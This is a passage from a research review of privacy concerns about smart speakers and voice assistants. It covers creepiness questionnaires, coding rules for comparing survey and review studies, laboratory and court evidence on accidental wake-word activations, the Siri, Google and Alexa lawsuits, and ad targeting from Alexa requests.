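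People also call threats they clearly understand "creepy". One focus group participant imagined someone hacking a camera in her bedroom and watching her, which she found "really creepy". By the strict definition, her reaction is closer to fear.

### Three questionnaires

Researchers have developed at least three questionnaires to measure creepiness. *Introducing and Testing the Creepiness of Situation Scale (CRoSS)* (Langer and König, 2018) presents one for situations of any kind. *Creepy Technology* (Woźniak, Karolus and colleagues, 2021) presents the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale, which is for first encounters with a new technology. *Creepy Assistant* (Phinnemore, Reza and colleagues, 2023) presents one for voice assistants. In all three, people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

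| Questionnaire | What it measures | Sample statement | People who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and König, 10 statements | Emotional creepiness (unease) and creepy ambiguity (not knowing how to judge the situation or behave in it) | "I did not know how to judge this situation" | 300 Americans, 302 Germans, another 153 Germans, and 128 people in a public place |
| Woźniak and colleagues, 8 statements | Implied malice (the designer seems to have bad intentions), undesirability (the device seems out of place) and unpredictability | "The design of this system is unethical" | 209 people to select the statements, 100 to test them and 20 who answered twice |
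| Phinnemore and colleagues, 7 statements | A single score covering control, intentions, privacy, behaviour and value | "This voice assistant is collecting too much data about me" | 198 people to select the statements, two groups of 100 to test them and 19 who answered twice |

Langer and König showed their first three groups a video in which a computer freezes and its owner starts texting a friend for help. Before the owner can send the message, a stranger phones, describes the fault and offers to fix it. When asked what had happened, some viewers called the call creepy, others thought a hacker had attacked the computer, and one saw a breach of privacy. A few blamed the owner for switching the computer off. A researcher categorizing only these descriptions would put the same event into several categories.

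The 153 Germans also rated their privacy concerns, which correlated at 0.36 with creepiness and so account for about 13% of its variation. If creepiness were just another name for privacy concern, the correlation should be much higher. Everyone in this study watched the same video, so the correlation might be somewhat higher across a range of devices.

People who found the situation less transparent reported more ambiguity (the correlation between transparency and ambiguity was -0.34), but transparency was not significantly related to emotional creepiness. Explaining a device might therefore reduce confusion without removing the unease, although a correlation can't establish that an explanation would have this effect.

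In the fourth study, an experimenter approached 128 people in a public place and asked them to rate the encounter. People rated it creepier at night than during the day, which shows that the scale also detects unease unrelated to technology. Women reported more creepiness than men in this study and among the 153 Germans. The mostly male 2018 student survey may therefore have found less creepiness than a survey with equal numbers of men and women would have.

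The 2021 scale suits smart speakers less well. Woźniak and colleagues chose its statements by asking people about research prototypes, including electronics worn on the skin and a remote-controlled device for wiping a person's bottom. One statement is "I would feel uneasy wearing this system in public". In the main test, people watched someone log in to a computer with either a typed password or a device that reads brain waves. On a scale from 9 to 63, the password scored an average of 22 and the brain-wave login 35.

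None of the eight statements mentions listening or personal data, but privacy is still part of what makes a device creepy. To illustrate implied malice, Woźniak and colleagues quote a focus group participant who thought Alexa was "super creepy" when it came out and still sometimes suspects that someone is listening in.

Phinnemore and colleagues used their own scale and the 2021 scale to compare two voice assistants. The 100 participants had all used a voice assistant, and each watched a video of either an ordinary one or a strange one that whispered at odd moments and corrected itself. On the researchers' own scale, which runs from 7 to 49, the average score was 22.1 for the ordinary assistant and 36.7 for the strange one. On the 2021 scale, the ordinary assistant scored highest on the statement about wearing it in public, which hardly applies to a speaker.

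Of the seven statements in the voice assistant scale, the one about collecting too much data scored highest for both assistants, but its score differed least between them (by 1.78 points). Scores differed most for deceptive behaviour (2.62) and breaking social norms (2.46). This suggests that one assistant seems creepier than another mainly because of how it behaves, while people are suspicious of both over data collection. However, the researchers wrote the videos to illustrate all seven statements, so the pattern may partly reflect their scripts.

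In an earlier test, people who had never used a voice assistant gave the ordinary one an average score of 26.0, compared with 21.9 among users. Phinnemore and colleagues conclude that non-users find all voice assistants creepy, and they recommend the scale only for people who have used one. The conclusion is too strong, because 26 is below the midpoint of 28 and, with 25 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.12).

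These questionnaires can't settle whether creepiness is a privacy concern, because their designers had already decided differently whether to count privacy as part of it. Phinnemore and colleagues included data collection in their definition of a creepy assistant, so their scores will rise with privacy concern almost automatically. Langer and König asked only about unease and confusion, so their modest correlation with privacy concern is more informative.

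### Whether people reject devices they find creepy

Some evidence suggests that people are less willing to use systems they find creepy. In the test with the password and the brain-wave login, creepiness scores correlated at -0.42 with people's intention to use the system. The correlation was weakest for implied malice (-0.24), the dimension closest to privacy, and strongest for unpredictability (-0.50). Familiarity could explain part of these correlations, since everyone already uses passwords.

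Studies from 2025 treat creepiness as a possible reason for rejecting voice assistants. Gelibolu (2025), in *The Role of Perceived Creepiness and Consumer Resistance in Consumer Habits*, examines its effects on shopping by voice. Maduku, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the ‘Dark Side’ of AI-Powered Digital Assistants*, ask whether it depends on the user, for example on how much someone avoids uncertainty. That trait could matter if creepiness is a response to ambiguity. *Motivators and Demotivators of Consumers’ Smart Voice Assistant Usage for Online Shopping* (2025) treats cynicism about privacy as a possible cause of creepiness rather than part of it.

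Researchers have also put the 2021 scale to new uses, though not mainly with speakers. In *Applying the perceived creepiness of technology scale to social robots*, Turner, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used it to compare robots. The 2023 comparison by Phinnemore and colleagues still seems to be its clearest application to a voice assistant.

Many reviewers who called a speaker creepy recommended it anyway. One wrote that "it works great but so creepy", and another called it "creepy but amazingly priceless". A third had "creepy privacy concerns" about Google listening all the time but was "still in for using one". Fruchter and Liccardi counted 99 positive reviews, but that figure combines reviews about creepiness with reviews about personal limits on privacy, so we don't know how many of the 134 reviews about creepiness were positive.

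These reviews are consistent with the correlation between creepiness and lower intention to use. Raff and colleagues use a theory in which people can have reasons both for and against a technology, so someone can find a device creepy and still worth having. Reviews also leave out most people who found the idea too creepy to buy a speaker. We should therefore expect more people to refuse a device with a high creepiness score, but an owner who calls a speaker creepy may still fully intend to keep it.

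### A separate category or a second label

One woman found it "really creepy" that someone might hack a bedroom camera and watch her. If each answer can have only one code, the coder has to choose between hacking and creepiness. Under a codebook that reserves creepiness for people who name no harm, the coder would choose hacking, and her unease would go unrecorded. If the coder instead chose creepiness because she used the word "creepy", the study would count one fewer person worried about hackers.

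The alternative is to record the threat and the feeling separately. Her threat is then hacking and her feeling is creepiness. Here is how the two methods would treat her answer and three others:

| Remark | One code per answer | Threat and feeling recorded separately |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could hack the camera and watch, which is "really creepy" | Hacking | Hacking, creepy |
| It is creepy if the device keeps listening when the user wants it to stop | Eavesdropping | Eavesdropping, creepy |
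| "It works great but so creepy" | Creepiness | No threat named, creepy |
| The Echo gives a "sudden creepy laugh" | Creepiness | No threat named, creepy |

With one code per answer, creepiness applies to two of the four remarks. With a second label, it applies to all four.

The case for a separate category is that it captures concerns the other codes miss. The laugh and the invisible person aren't really about hackers, recordings or data, so without a code for creepiness, researchers would have to force them into another category or leave them out. People who favour a separate category can also cite the psychologists' definition, since someone who names a specific threat is no longer describing an ambiguous one. And if the feeling predicts whether people will use a device, a study that leaves it out will miss one reason people refuse to.

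This last argument supports a second label better than it supports a narrow category. If unease makes people reject speakers, researchers should record it for everyone who feels it, but a narrow category leaves out people who can explain why they feel uneasy.

The second label is better, mainly because it preserves more information. Researchers who want the narrow category can still count the answers marked "creepy" that name no threat. With a single code, they can't tell whether people whose answers were coded as hacking or eavesdropping also found the device creepy.

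A second label creates extra work, and coders will need a rule for how explicit the feeling must be. One woman in the US focus groups said not knowing what a device recorded "freaks me out", and one UK interviewee said a device with a mind of its own "weirds me out". Both seem to mean much the same as "creepy", but "I don't like it" probably doesn't. Coders could start with a short list of accepted phrases and add to it as they read.

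Comparisons with older studies also need care. The 2018 survey counted 4% of students under creepiness, but that figure may leave out others who found hackers or constant listening creepy. The researchers published too few answers for anyone else to recode them.

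## How often each worry is reported across the studies

Surveys, reviews and interviews about home assistants categorize worries differently, so readers can't compare the published percentages directly. A shared list needs two categories besides the five recurring worries, which don't cover other people in the home, such as a brother who plays back someone's requests, or the government, such as a court that demands them.

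### Rules for a common list

| Worry | What counts | What does not count | Borderline answer it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | An outsider breaks into the device, the account or the company's servers | An employee who has permission to listen | A thief steals a stored recording |
| Data collection | What the company gathers, uses, shares or sells | How long the company keeps recordings | A contractor checks a deliberate request |
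| Eavesdropping | The device hears or records talk not meant for it | Advertisements based on deliberate requests | A contractor hears a family argument |
| Storage | Where and for how long the company keeps recordings, and whether deletion works | Theft of a recording | A deleted recording may still exist |
| Creepiness | Unease without a definite harm | "Creepy" followed by a reason that fits another row | The device laughs for no reason |
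| Other people in the home | Relatives, housemates or guests learn something private or misuse the device | A burglar or a distant hacker | A brother looks through the request history |
| Government | Police, courts or intelligence agencies listen or obtain recordings | Criminal hackers | A court issues a subpoena for recordings |

For most borderline answers, the coder should code the event the person fears rather than the circumstances that make it possible. For example, someone who fears that thieves will steal their recordings is worried about hacking, even though the theft is possible only if the company has kept the recordings. If they also object to the company keeping recordings, the answer needs a second code for storage.

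The contractor is harder to place because the right row depends on what the contractor hears. Checking a weather request belongs under data collection because the company collects requests on purpose, while overhearing a family argument belongs in the other row because the company should never have received the recording. Some people will just write "Amazon staff listen to you", which fits either row, but data collection is the better choice because the company decided to use human reviewers.

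The last two rows are about who gets the information, while most of the others are about what happens to it, so some answers fit a row of each kind. One owner in Malkin and colleagues' survey wondered whether the speaker was recording everything for government agencies, which is a worry about both eavesdropping and the government. If a study allows only one code per answer, this one should go under government, because otherwise most government cases would be counted as eavesdropping. This slightly lowers the count for eavesdropping.

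Some worries are hard to classify. In several of the studies covered by *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants*, people worried that a neighbour might shout commands from outside. Hacking is probably the closest row, because an outsider gains control of the device, though without breaking into anything.

### The studies side by side

The next table applies these rules to six studies. An empty cell means the researchers did not ask about the worry or did not publish a count. Both sets of ratings run from 1 to 5, but their labels differ.

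| | Manikonda and colleagues | Fruchter and Liccardi | Protick and colleagues | Malkin and colleagues | *Privacy and smart speakers* | *From Framework to Practice* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51 students | 109,536 reviews | 32,069 speaker reviews | US owners, or recordings they heard | 263 British Echo owners, mean rating | 469 young Canadians, mean rating |
| Hacking | 16% | | 0.9 to 2.5% | | Between 1.69 and 3.14 | 3.72 |
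| Data collection | 16% | 0.20% | 0.43% | 49% of recordings | 3.14 | 3.53 |
| Eavesdropping | 22% | | 1.56% | | 3.44 | 3.62 |
| Storage | 6% | | 0.07% | 47% of recordings | | 3.56 |
| Creepiness | 2% | 0.12% | | | | |
| Other people in the home | | | | 25% of owners | 1.69 | |
| Government | 2% | | | | Between 1.69 and 3.14 | |

The students' creepiness figure is 2% in the table instead of the published 4% because one of the two students counted there objected that recordings "can be used as evidence". Under the common rules, that student belongs in the government row. The three students who said only that their privacy should be respected don't fit in any row.

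Protick and colleagues split hacking into three themes (authentication, authorization and data theft), and a review could have more than one. The hacking figure for the reviews they studied is therefore a range, because anywhere from 302 to 802 reviews could have raised at least one of the three. The eavesdropping figure comes from their surveillance theme, which is broader and probably includes some reviewers who feared the government.

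For the American owners, the data collection figure is the share of recordings for which participants rejected the company's own promotional offers, and the storage figure is the share for which they rejected permanent storage. Neither figure measures how many owners worry.

The British figure for eavesdropping is the score for a single statement, about contractors listening to private conversations, which the researchers singled out because it scored highest. The other British figures are averages of several statements, so eavesdropping's lead in that column looks larger than it is. The figure for data collection is the rating for app developers. The Canadian survey's statement about hacking refers to "unauthorized parties", which could include a relative.

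The interviews are left out because the number of interviewees who mention a worry doesn't estimate how common it is among users. They still help check that the list of worries covers what people talk about.

### Merging and splitting categories

Eavesdropping is the students' most frequently reported worry in the common table only because the table merges "recording private conversations" (six students) with "listening 24/7" (five). In the original paper, hacking and data collection were reported most often, by eight students each.

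Merging different categories gives a different result. For example, many researchers would reasonably combine data collection and data storage, since both concern what the company does with information.

| Categories used | Largest groups among the 51 students |
|---|---|
| The seven published categories | Hacking 8, data collection 8 |
| Recording and listening merged | Eavesdropping 11, hacking 8, data collection 8 |
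| Data collection and storage also merged | Eavesdropping 11, the company's handling of data 11, hacking 8 |

Splitting a category has the opposite effect. The NIST interviewers separated attacks on the home device from breaches at the company. One student's fear that malware or "cybersecurity breaches" could intercept information could fit either category. If the eight hacking answers divided evenly between the two, each would have four students and rank below constant listening in the original list.

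None of these rankings is reliable. Eavesdropping's lead over hacking, 11 students to eight, has a p-value of about 0.65 by the coin-toss method used earlier for the student survey. The rankings also depend on how worries are grouped, which a larger sample would not fix. In the 2023 reviews, surveillance comes first with 501 reviews if authentication, authorization and data theft are counted separately. If those three are merged as hacking, hacking could have as many as 802 reviews and overtake surveillance. Whether it does depends on how many reviews had more than one of the three themes, which Protick and colleagues could count but did not report.

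Researchers should therefore choose their categories before they see which is most common, and explain the choice. Merging recording and listening makes sense because the students didn't separate the two in their answers. Merging data collection and storage makes less sense, because an owner may be happy for Amazon to process a request but object if it keeps the recording for ten years.

### Why the share with any concern varies so much

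About 2% of product reviews in one study, 28% of American owners in another and 69% of students in a third expressed a privacy concern. Averaging these figures would be a mistake, since the reviews far outnumber the people and pooling them all would give 2.1%.

The gap between reviews and surveys exists mostly because surveys ask people about privacy, while nobody asked the reviewers. YouGov's polling shows a similar effect. In *Americans use digital assistants mainly for weather, music and timers*, users' three leading frustrations are that the assistant doesn't understand them (27%), is inaccurate (12%) and is less smart than they expected (10%). Privacy isn't among the three, although many users say they are concerned about it when surveys ask directly.

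But prompting can't explain why the students reported so much more concern than the American owners, since both groups answered direct questions about privacy. Chance can't explain it either, because the difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25 to 55.

Owners answered this question after listening to their own recordings, which should have made them more concerned. But the question covered only concerns "in the past", so the answers left out any unease the survey caused. Even if the 24% who planned new precautions because of the survey had all been unconcerned before, adding them to the 28% would give only 52%, still well below the students' 69%.

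The students may also have had two chances to mention a concern, the second right after they learned that the device is always listening. This could explain much of the difference.

Differences between the samples probably matter too. The American survey accepted only regular users who were willing to install the researchers' software, which would tend to exclude worried people. In *From Framework to Practice*, Canadians who used an assistant daily or weekly rated their perceived risk at 3.50 on average, compared with 3.72 among those who used one monthly or rarely. This small difference may arise because worried people use assistants less or because regular use makes people relax. Either way, a survey of regular users will find slightly less concern.

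The gap between users and people without an assistant may be larger. *Privacy and smart speakers* describes a survey of 1,160 people by Liao and colleagues, in which users had fewer privacy concerns than non-users. This can't explain the difference between the students and the American owners, since nearly all of them were users, but it means that none of the three headline figures describes the public as a whole.

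Gender probably explains little of the difference in concern between the students and the owners. Men and women in the Canadian survey gave almost identical ratings of perceived risk (3.59 and 3.56). If women do worry more, the mostly male students should have reported less concern than the owners, but they reported more.

The date of a study seems to explain little of the difference in reported concern. The two counts of Amazon speaker reviews gave almost the same share, although they were about five years apart. Concern rose seven points in Voicebot's polls during 2019, a year of bad publicity, but a rise of that size would cover only about a sixth of the gap between 28% and 69%. News more clearly affects which worries people can name, such as the one about contractors.

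The same worry can look common or rare depending on the group used to calculate the percentage. Creepiness appears in 5.9% of the reviews that Fruchter and Liccardi had already flagged as being about privacy, while 16% of all the students surveyed worried about hacking. These figures are not directly comparable because only the reviews were preselected for privacy.

The denominator can also change within a paper. Malkin and colleagues had 116 participants, but no whole number out of 116 gives 28.3%. The figure matches 32 out of 113, so three people probably skipped the question. The 25.2% who were uncomfortable with relatives reviewing their requests matches 26 of the 103 people who took part in the main study after the pilot. These differences barely affect the results, but papers should state the denominator for each percentage.

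Prompting is therefore the best explanation for the gap between reviews and surveys. Differences in question wording, question order and who took part probably explain most of the gap between the two surveys. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. Researchers could do so by randomly giving owners different versions of one questionnaire, for example with and without the words "in the past".

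### Why an average rating is not a share of people

The Canadian survey's average of 3.62 out of 5 for covert recording measures how strongly respondents agreed on average, not how many people were worried. Dividing it by five gives 72%, but the lowest possible score is 1, so a group in which everyone strongly disagreed would still come out at 20%. Rescaling the range so that 1 becomes zero gives 66%, which is still an average strength of agreement rather than a share of people.

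Two groups can have the same average and very different numbers of worried people. Here are two invented groups of 100:

| | Strongly disagree (1) | Disagree (2) | Neutral (3) | Agree (4) | Strongly agree (5) | Mean | Agree or strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 70 | 10 | 3.60 | 80% |
| Group B | 0 | 14 | 49 | 0 | 37 | 3.60 | 37% |

The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, doesn't separate these groups either. It is 1.11 for group A, 1.12 for group B and 1.12 for the Canadian statement. If we know only the statement's mean, the share of Canadians who agreed or strongly agreed could be anywhere between 31% and 87%. The invented groups are unusual, so the real share is probably somewhere in the middle, but we would need the number of people who chose each answer to calculate it.

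Even with those numbers, researchers would have to decide which scores count as worried. A 3 means "moderate concern" on the British scale but is the neutral midpoint of the Canadian one, so counting everyone at 3 or above as worried would include undecided people in Canada.

Ratings can still show which of two worries is stronger within one survey if the statements are worded similarly, but they can't be combined with the students' percentages or ranked against them.

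### National polls of 2025 and 2026

Larger polls better show the general level of concern, but they rarely separate one worry from another. Best of AI's *Amazon Teases Big Alexa AI Upgrade Tomorrow* (2025) summarises a CNET survey of over 2,000 US adults in which 73% had privacy concerns about adding AI to voice assistants and half distrusted home voice assistants.

The 73% and the students' 69% measure different things. CNET asked about AI upgrades that most people had not yet tried, while the students wrote about a device they already had. It is also unclear who the 73% covers, because Best of AI describes it as a share of "voice assistant users" in one place and of "home voice assistant users" in another. The first group could include people who only use Siri on a phone.

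YouGov asked people who don't use a digital assistant why they don't. The most common reason was that they didn't see the need (42%), followed by privacy (19%). YouGov counted finding the technology "creepy" as a separate reason, which 9% gave. Between 19% and 28% of non-users therefore had at least one of these two objections, depending on how many reported both. A poll that offered only "privacy" could miss some of the people who find the technology creepy.

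YouGov's 19% is a better guide to how many non-users object on privacy grounds than the Michigan interviews, because the interviews covered only people who had considered a speaker and decided against it.

Another poll asked about AI on devices in general, so it is weak evidence about speakers in particular. Tom's Hardware's *One third of consumers reject AI on their devices* reports that 35% of those questioned were not interested in AI on their devices, and that 59% of this group thought it would affect their privacy. That is about 21% of everyone questioned, not 59%. The real share with privacy concerns is probably higher than 21%, since some of the people who were interested in AI may also have worried about privacy.

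About a third of US adults have a smart speaker, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people designed to represent all US adults. If 28% of today's owners had been worried at some point, as in the Berkeley survey, they would make up only about 9% of adults. That calculation combines surveys seven years apart, so it is useful only for showing how much the figure depends on whether it is a share of owners or of all adults.

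"Smart home" polls cover an even broader group. Direct Message News' *Smart home tech is widespread in the US* (2026) reports on a OnePoll survey that put ownership above 80%, and lists privacy, cost and reliability as persistent concerns. That is a much higher ownership rate than Pew found for smart speakers, so most of the difference must come from other products. Someone worried about a doorbell camera would count as a concerned smart home owner even without a home assistant.

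### What the systematic review adds

*A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* found that privacy was the concern researchers had studied most. The review can also be used to check whether the common list leaves out anything important. The reviewers searched four databases for work published since 2012 and found 1,230 papers. They kept those with significant findings on ethical concerns about assistants at home or on a phone, added 22 they already knew of, and analysed 117 in full.

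The review's main privacy themes match the common list fairly well. People worried about what vendors and other companies did with data, about others who used the same device, and about data breaches. When they named anyone else who might want their data, they mostly named the government or an unspecified person with bad intentions. This supports giving the government and other people in the home their own rows, which the student survey did not.

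Uncertainty was also common in the NIST interviews, but of all the themes it fits the list of worries least well. Someone who doesn't know when the assistant stores recordings could be counted under eavesdropping, storage or data collection. It may be better to record uncertainty as a second label, as with creepiness, because an owner can be unsure about any worry on the list.

The review counts papers, not people, so it can show how often researchers study each worry but not how common the worry is among users. Its evidence also comes from a narrow range of places. Of the 85 papers with human participants, 80 drew all or most of them from North America or Europe, including 47 papers that drew them from the United States. The searches ended in November 2021, so the review leaves out the newer work from Saudi Arabia and China.

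Its researchers are wary of comparisons like the table above. They argue that putting numbers on concerns encourages people to compare them even when the definitions differ, and that some aspects of privacy need methods that pay more attention to people's experiences. The students' changing ranking shows that the warning about definitions is justified. But readers will compare published percentages anyway, and it is safer if they can see what each percentage is based on and where figures are missing.

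### Which orderings hold across methods

The most consistent finding is that people object more to other companies having their data than to the assistant's provider having it. This was true in the British and Chinese surveys, and also in the American one, where owners rejected promotional offers from other companies for more of their recordings than offers from Amazon or Google. All three surveys prompted people with a list, so it is less certain that owners would make this distinction unprompted.

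People who control a speaker also tend to worry less about their household than about outsiders. Household members received the lowest rating in the British survey, and about three-quarters of the American owners did not mind relatives reviewing their requests. This ordering may not hold for other people in the home. Malkin and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because they recruited only people who could control the device. In the Canadian interviews about shared speakers, which included other household members, participants expressed considerable worry about housemates when asked about them.

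Eavesdropping comes up more often than storage when people use their own words. The count among the students was 11 to 3, but these numbers are small (p = 0.06). The 2023 reviews are much stronger evidence, with 501 about surveillance and 21 about storage. In the NIST interviews, participants mentioned access to audio and video more than any other worry. The difference almost disappears in the Canadian survey, which asked about both, probably because people think of eavesdropping themselves but worry about storage when reminded of it.

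Neither hacking nor data collection is consistently the more common worry. They tied among the students, but hacking was more common in the 2023 reviews, even on the lowest count, and scored slightly higher in Canada. In Britain, people worried less about strangers such as hackers than about app developers. Wording may explain the difference between the two countries, since the Canadian statement was about whether unauthorized access could happen and the British question was about how concerned people were.

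The most common worry is hacking, data collection, eavesdropping or contractors, depending on a study's method and categories. Creepiness has the lowest share in the student survey, but mainly because of the coding rule, and most of the other studies did not measure it.

### What a study needs to report

Most of these problems would be easy to avoid. To make its figures comparable with others, a study should report:

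- the exact wording of each question, and what respondents had read or heard beforehand
- when the survey took place, how the researchers found participants, and which devices those people owned
- the number of people behind every percentage, including those with no concern and those who skipped the question
- the codebook, the agreement between coders for each category, and whether an answer could have several codes
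- how many people had each combination of codes, so that others can merge categories without counting anyone twice
- for rating scales, how many people chose each point as well as the mean

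## Which of the feared events have been documented

A feared event is documented and common if it happens in the ordinary use of most devices. It is documented but rare if there are known cases and no sign that most owners will experience it. It is not documented if nobody has produced good evidence of it. An undocumented event may still happen, because outsiders would struggle to notice something like a quiet theft of recordings.

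### Accidental activations in the laboratory

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often speakers activate when nobody has said the wake word. They put seven speakers in a cabinet and played them 134 hours from 12 Netflix series, about a million words of dialogue. A camera recorded when each speaker lit up, and a router recorded the data it sent. The researchers also checked the activation histories that Amazon and Google show users. They used subtitles to discard activations where a character had said the wake word. They ran the whole test twice in the United States and twice in the UK.

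The paper's abstract gives a rate of 0.95 accidental activations per hour. Dubois and colleagues explain on their project page that this was the rate for one device, the Google Home Mini, during one TV series, *The West Wing*. Across all 12 series, the highest rate for any device was 0.40 per hour, for both the Invoke (a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana assistant) and a second-generation Echo Dot with "Echo" as its wake word.

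Even 0.40 activations per hour probably overstates the rate in a household that watches the shows once. The researchers pooled the activations from two rounds, counted repeats only once, and apparently divided the total by the hours in a single round. This gave the Invoke 54 activations. If none had occurred in both rounds, the average round would have had 27, or 0.20 per hour. The real rate is probably nearer to 0.20 than to 0.40, because most activations occurred less than a quarter of the times the shows were played.

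Most accidental activations were short, but half of those on Apple's HomePod lasted at least four seconds and a tenth lasted at least ten, which is long enough to record part of an argument. The phrase "I'm sorry" could activate the HomePod, and "I care about" could activate an Echo listening for "Alexa". The TV series *Narcos* caused the most activations relative to its amount of dialogue, mainly during Spanish or unclear English speech. People who speak English with a strong accent may therefore be more likely to be recorded accidentally.

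Dubois and colleagues found no evidence that the speakers record constantly. For the Echo Dots and the Google Home Mini, the lights, activation histories and network traffic almost always matched. In four cases a speaker lit up but its history had no record of it, and in three of these the traffic suggested the speaker had sent audio. The evidence is weaker for the HomePod, because its background traffic was too heavy for the researchers to tell when it was sending a recording.

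Constant recording has happened by mistake, however. The paper cites a bug that made the Google Home Mini send audio to Google continuously.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) and published more than 1,000 sounds that activated them. They also decrypted the traffic of a first-generation Echo and confirmed that it sent microphone audio only while its light was on. A Xiaomi speaker, however, seems to have uploaded, without lighting up, sounds that nearly matched its wake word.

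The Echo's software gave each sound a confidence score from 0 to 1 for being the wake word. The speaker normally activated above 0.57, but the threshold fell to 0.43 while it was playing music or during a call, so a phrase that would not normally wake it could do so then. Even when Amazon's servers rejected the sound, the speaker had already uploaded at least one or two seconds of audio. If the servers also mistook the sound for the wake word, the speaker could upload ten seconds or more.

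### Accidental activations at home

Evidence from Alexa users who sued in 2021 suggests that each device in a real home activates accidentally one to three times a month on average, or hundreds of millions of times across all devices since Alexa's launch (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). According to the same ruling, a device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard its wake word, and about one in a million of those decisions wrongly activates it. That works out to 2.4 accidental activations a month, which fits the users' estimate.

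These rates are far below those in the laboratory. At the laboratory rate of 0.20 to 0.40 accidental activations per hour, a household that watched three hours of television a day would have 18 to 36 a month. But the researchers played dense dialogue close to the speakers, and Echo Dots set to the wake word "Alexa" activated less often than the worst devices. Amazon's average also includes speakers in quiet rooms. The court's figures are a better estimate of how often a typical Echo activates by accident, though the laboratory test is more useful for comparing devices and finding triggers.

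According to the ruling, about 1% of Alexa's recordings are accidental, but owners have found higher shares in their own histories. The share was above 10% in the Berkeley survey, and 6 to 25% in seven users' histories if recordings that Alexa could not understand are included. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. If a character on television says "Alexa", the owner may call the recording unintended even though the device correctly recognised its wake word.

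Accidental recording is documented, and it is common, since even one accidental activation a month means a dozen a year. Amazon has described it internally as "exceedingly rare", according to the users who sued, but decided against calling it "very rare" in public because most people will eventually experience it. Both descriptions are defensible because a device picks up so many sounds that even a very low error rate produces repeated accidental activations for each owner.

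### When another person hears the recording

In 2018, a woman reported that her Alexa device had sent a voice message to one of her contacts. According to *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* (Loynds, 2026), Amazon explained that the device had misheard other speech as "Alexa" and "send message". This is a documented case of an especially alarming kind of eavesdropping, in which an acquaintance receives a recording the owner never meant to make. The device had to make at least two mistakes in a row, which helps explain why such reports are rare.

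Reports in 2019 revealed that employees and contractors listened to recordings to transcribe and label them, which was a regular practice rather than a fault. Some recordings contained intimate moments. Many companies paused this work after the reports, according to Schönherr and colleagues.

Human review of recordings is documented, but the chance that a reviewer will hear any particular recording seems to be low. Amazon says the sample is extremely small but gives no number. In the Alexa lawsuit, undisputed evidence showed that nobody had reviewed the accidental recordings linked to the plaintiffs' accounts. Across hundreds of millions of customers, even a very small sample could contain many private conversations.

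### The lawsuits over Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa

Users have sued all three companies over accidental recordings.

| Assistant | Outcome so far | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Apple settled in December 2024 | $95 million |
| Google Assistant | A judge gave the settlement final approval in October 2026 | $68 million |
| Alexa | A judge dismissed the consumer protection claim in March 2026 but let three people's wiretap claims continue | None |

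The Apple figure comes from Parameter. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that Google was accused of illegally recording private conversations and using them to target advertisements. Google denied wrongdoing, according to Parameter, and because it settled, the accusation was not tested at trial.

The Google settlement covers people who bought its devices, as well as users and members of their households whose speech the assistant recorded by mistake or whose recordings went to outside reviewers, according to PPC Land. About 1.49 million people made claims. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* that individual payments range from $2 to $56. Subtracting the lawyers' $22.7 million from the $68 million settlement leaves an average of about $30 per claimant before other costs.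 The payment amounts are weak evidence of how often each person was recorded.

The Alexa ruling is more informative because the judge, Robert Lasnik, examined evidence from both sides. He found that Amazon had not deceived customers about accidental activations, because it had told them that these happen and how. He assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon's statements about keeping and using these recordings had been misleading for some of the period. The plaintiffs still lost their consumer protection claim because they offered no evidence that they had read those statements.

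The three people whose wiretap claims continue all live with a device that somebody else registered, so they never accepted Amazon's terms. Judge Lasnik of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington contrasted their situation with an earlier case about email, in which the sender must have known that the message would be recorded. A conversation between two people in a kitchen, he wrote, "involved no technology whatsoever".

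One of the three, Lorlie Tesoriero, can sue under Washington's wiretap law only over recordings made before the lawsuit. Lasnik found that she consented to later recordings because she knew about accidental activations and continued to live with the device. People in her position may therefore weaken their legal claim if they learn about the risk and keep the speaker.

In 2025, the same judge had refused to let people without registered devices sue as a group. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), these people had no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Alexa had made of each of them. The evidence about guests and housemates has the same gap, since a count of recordings per device doesn't show whose voices were recorded.

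The case is ongoing. The users asked Lasnik in April 2026 to reinstate the consumer protection claim, and Amazon opposed the request in May, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

### Advertising based on what people ask Alexa

The best evidence on advertising comes from Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*. They set up ten Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account, and gave each of nine an invented interest, such as fashion, pets or religion. For each interest, a program installed the 50 most-reviewed skills and spoke sample commands to them. The tenth speaker served as a control, with no skills installed and no commands spoken to it.

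The researchers then visited the same websites with each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show it an ad. Websites often sell ad space through instant auctions, and advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about.

Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids. After the spoken commands, the median bid was at least twice the control's for eight of the nine interests, and about five times as high for pets. Bids were significantly higher for six interests.

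The paper's abstract reports bids up to 30 times higher, but that figure compares the highest bid for the health and fitness account with the control's average bid. Overall, that account's bids weren't significantly higher than the control's. A typical increase of two to five times is a better summary.

Amazon's files support the conclusion that it infers interests from requests. When the researchers asked for the data it held on each account, Amazon listed fashion as an interest for the fashion account and home and kitchen products for the smart home account. But it also listed pet supplies for the smart home account, and it returned no interests for six of the nine accounts.

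The researchers checked 255 of Amazon's advertisements by hand and found only a handful that clearly matched an account's interest. One, for a dehumidifier, appeared seven times, only for the health account, which had a skill about air quality.

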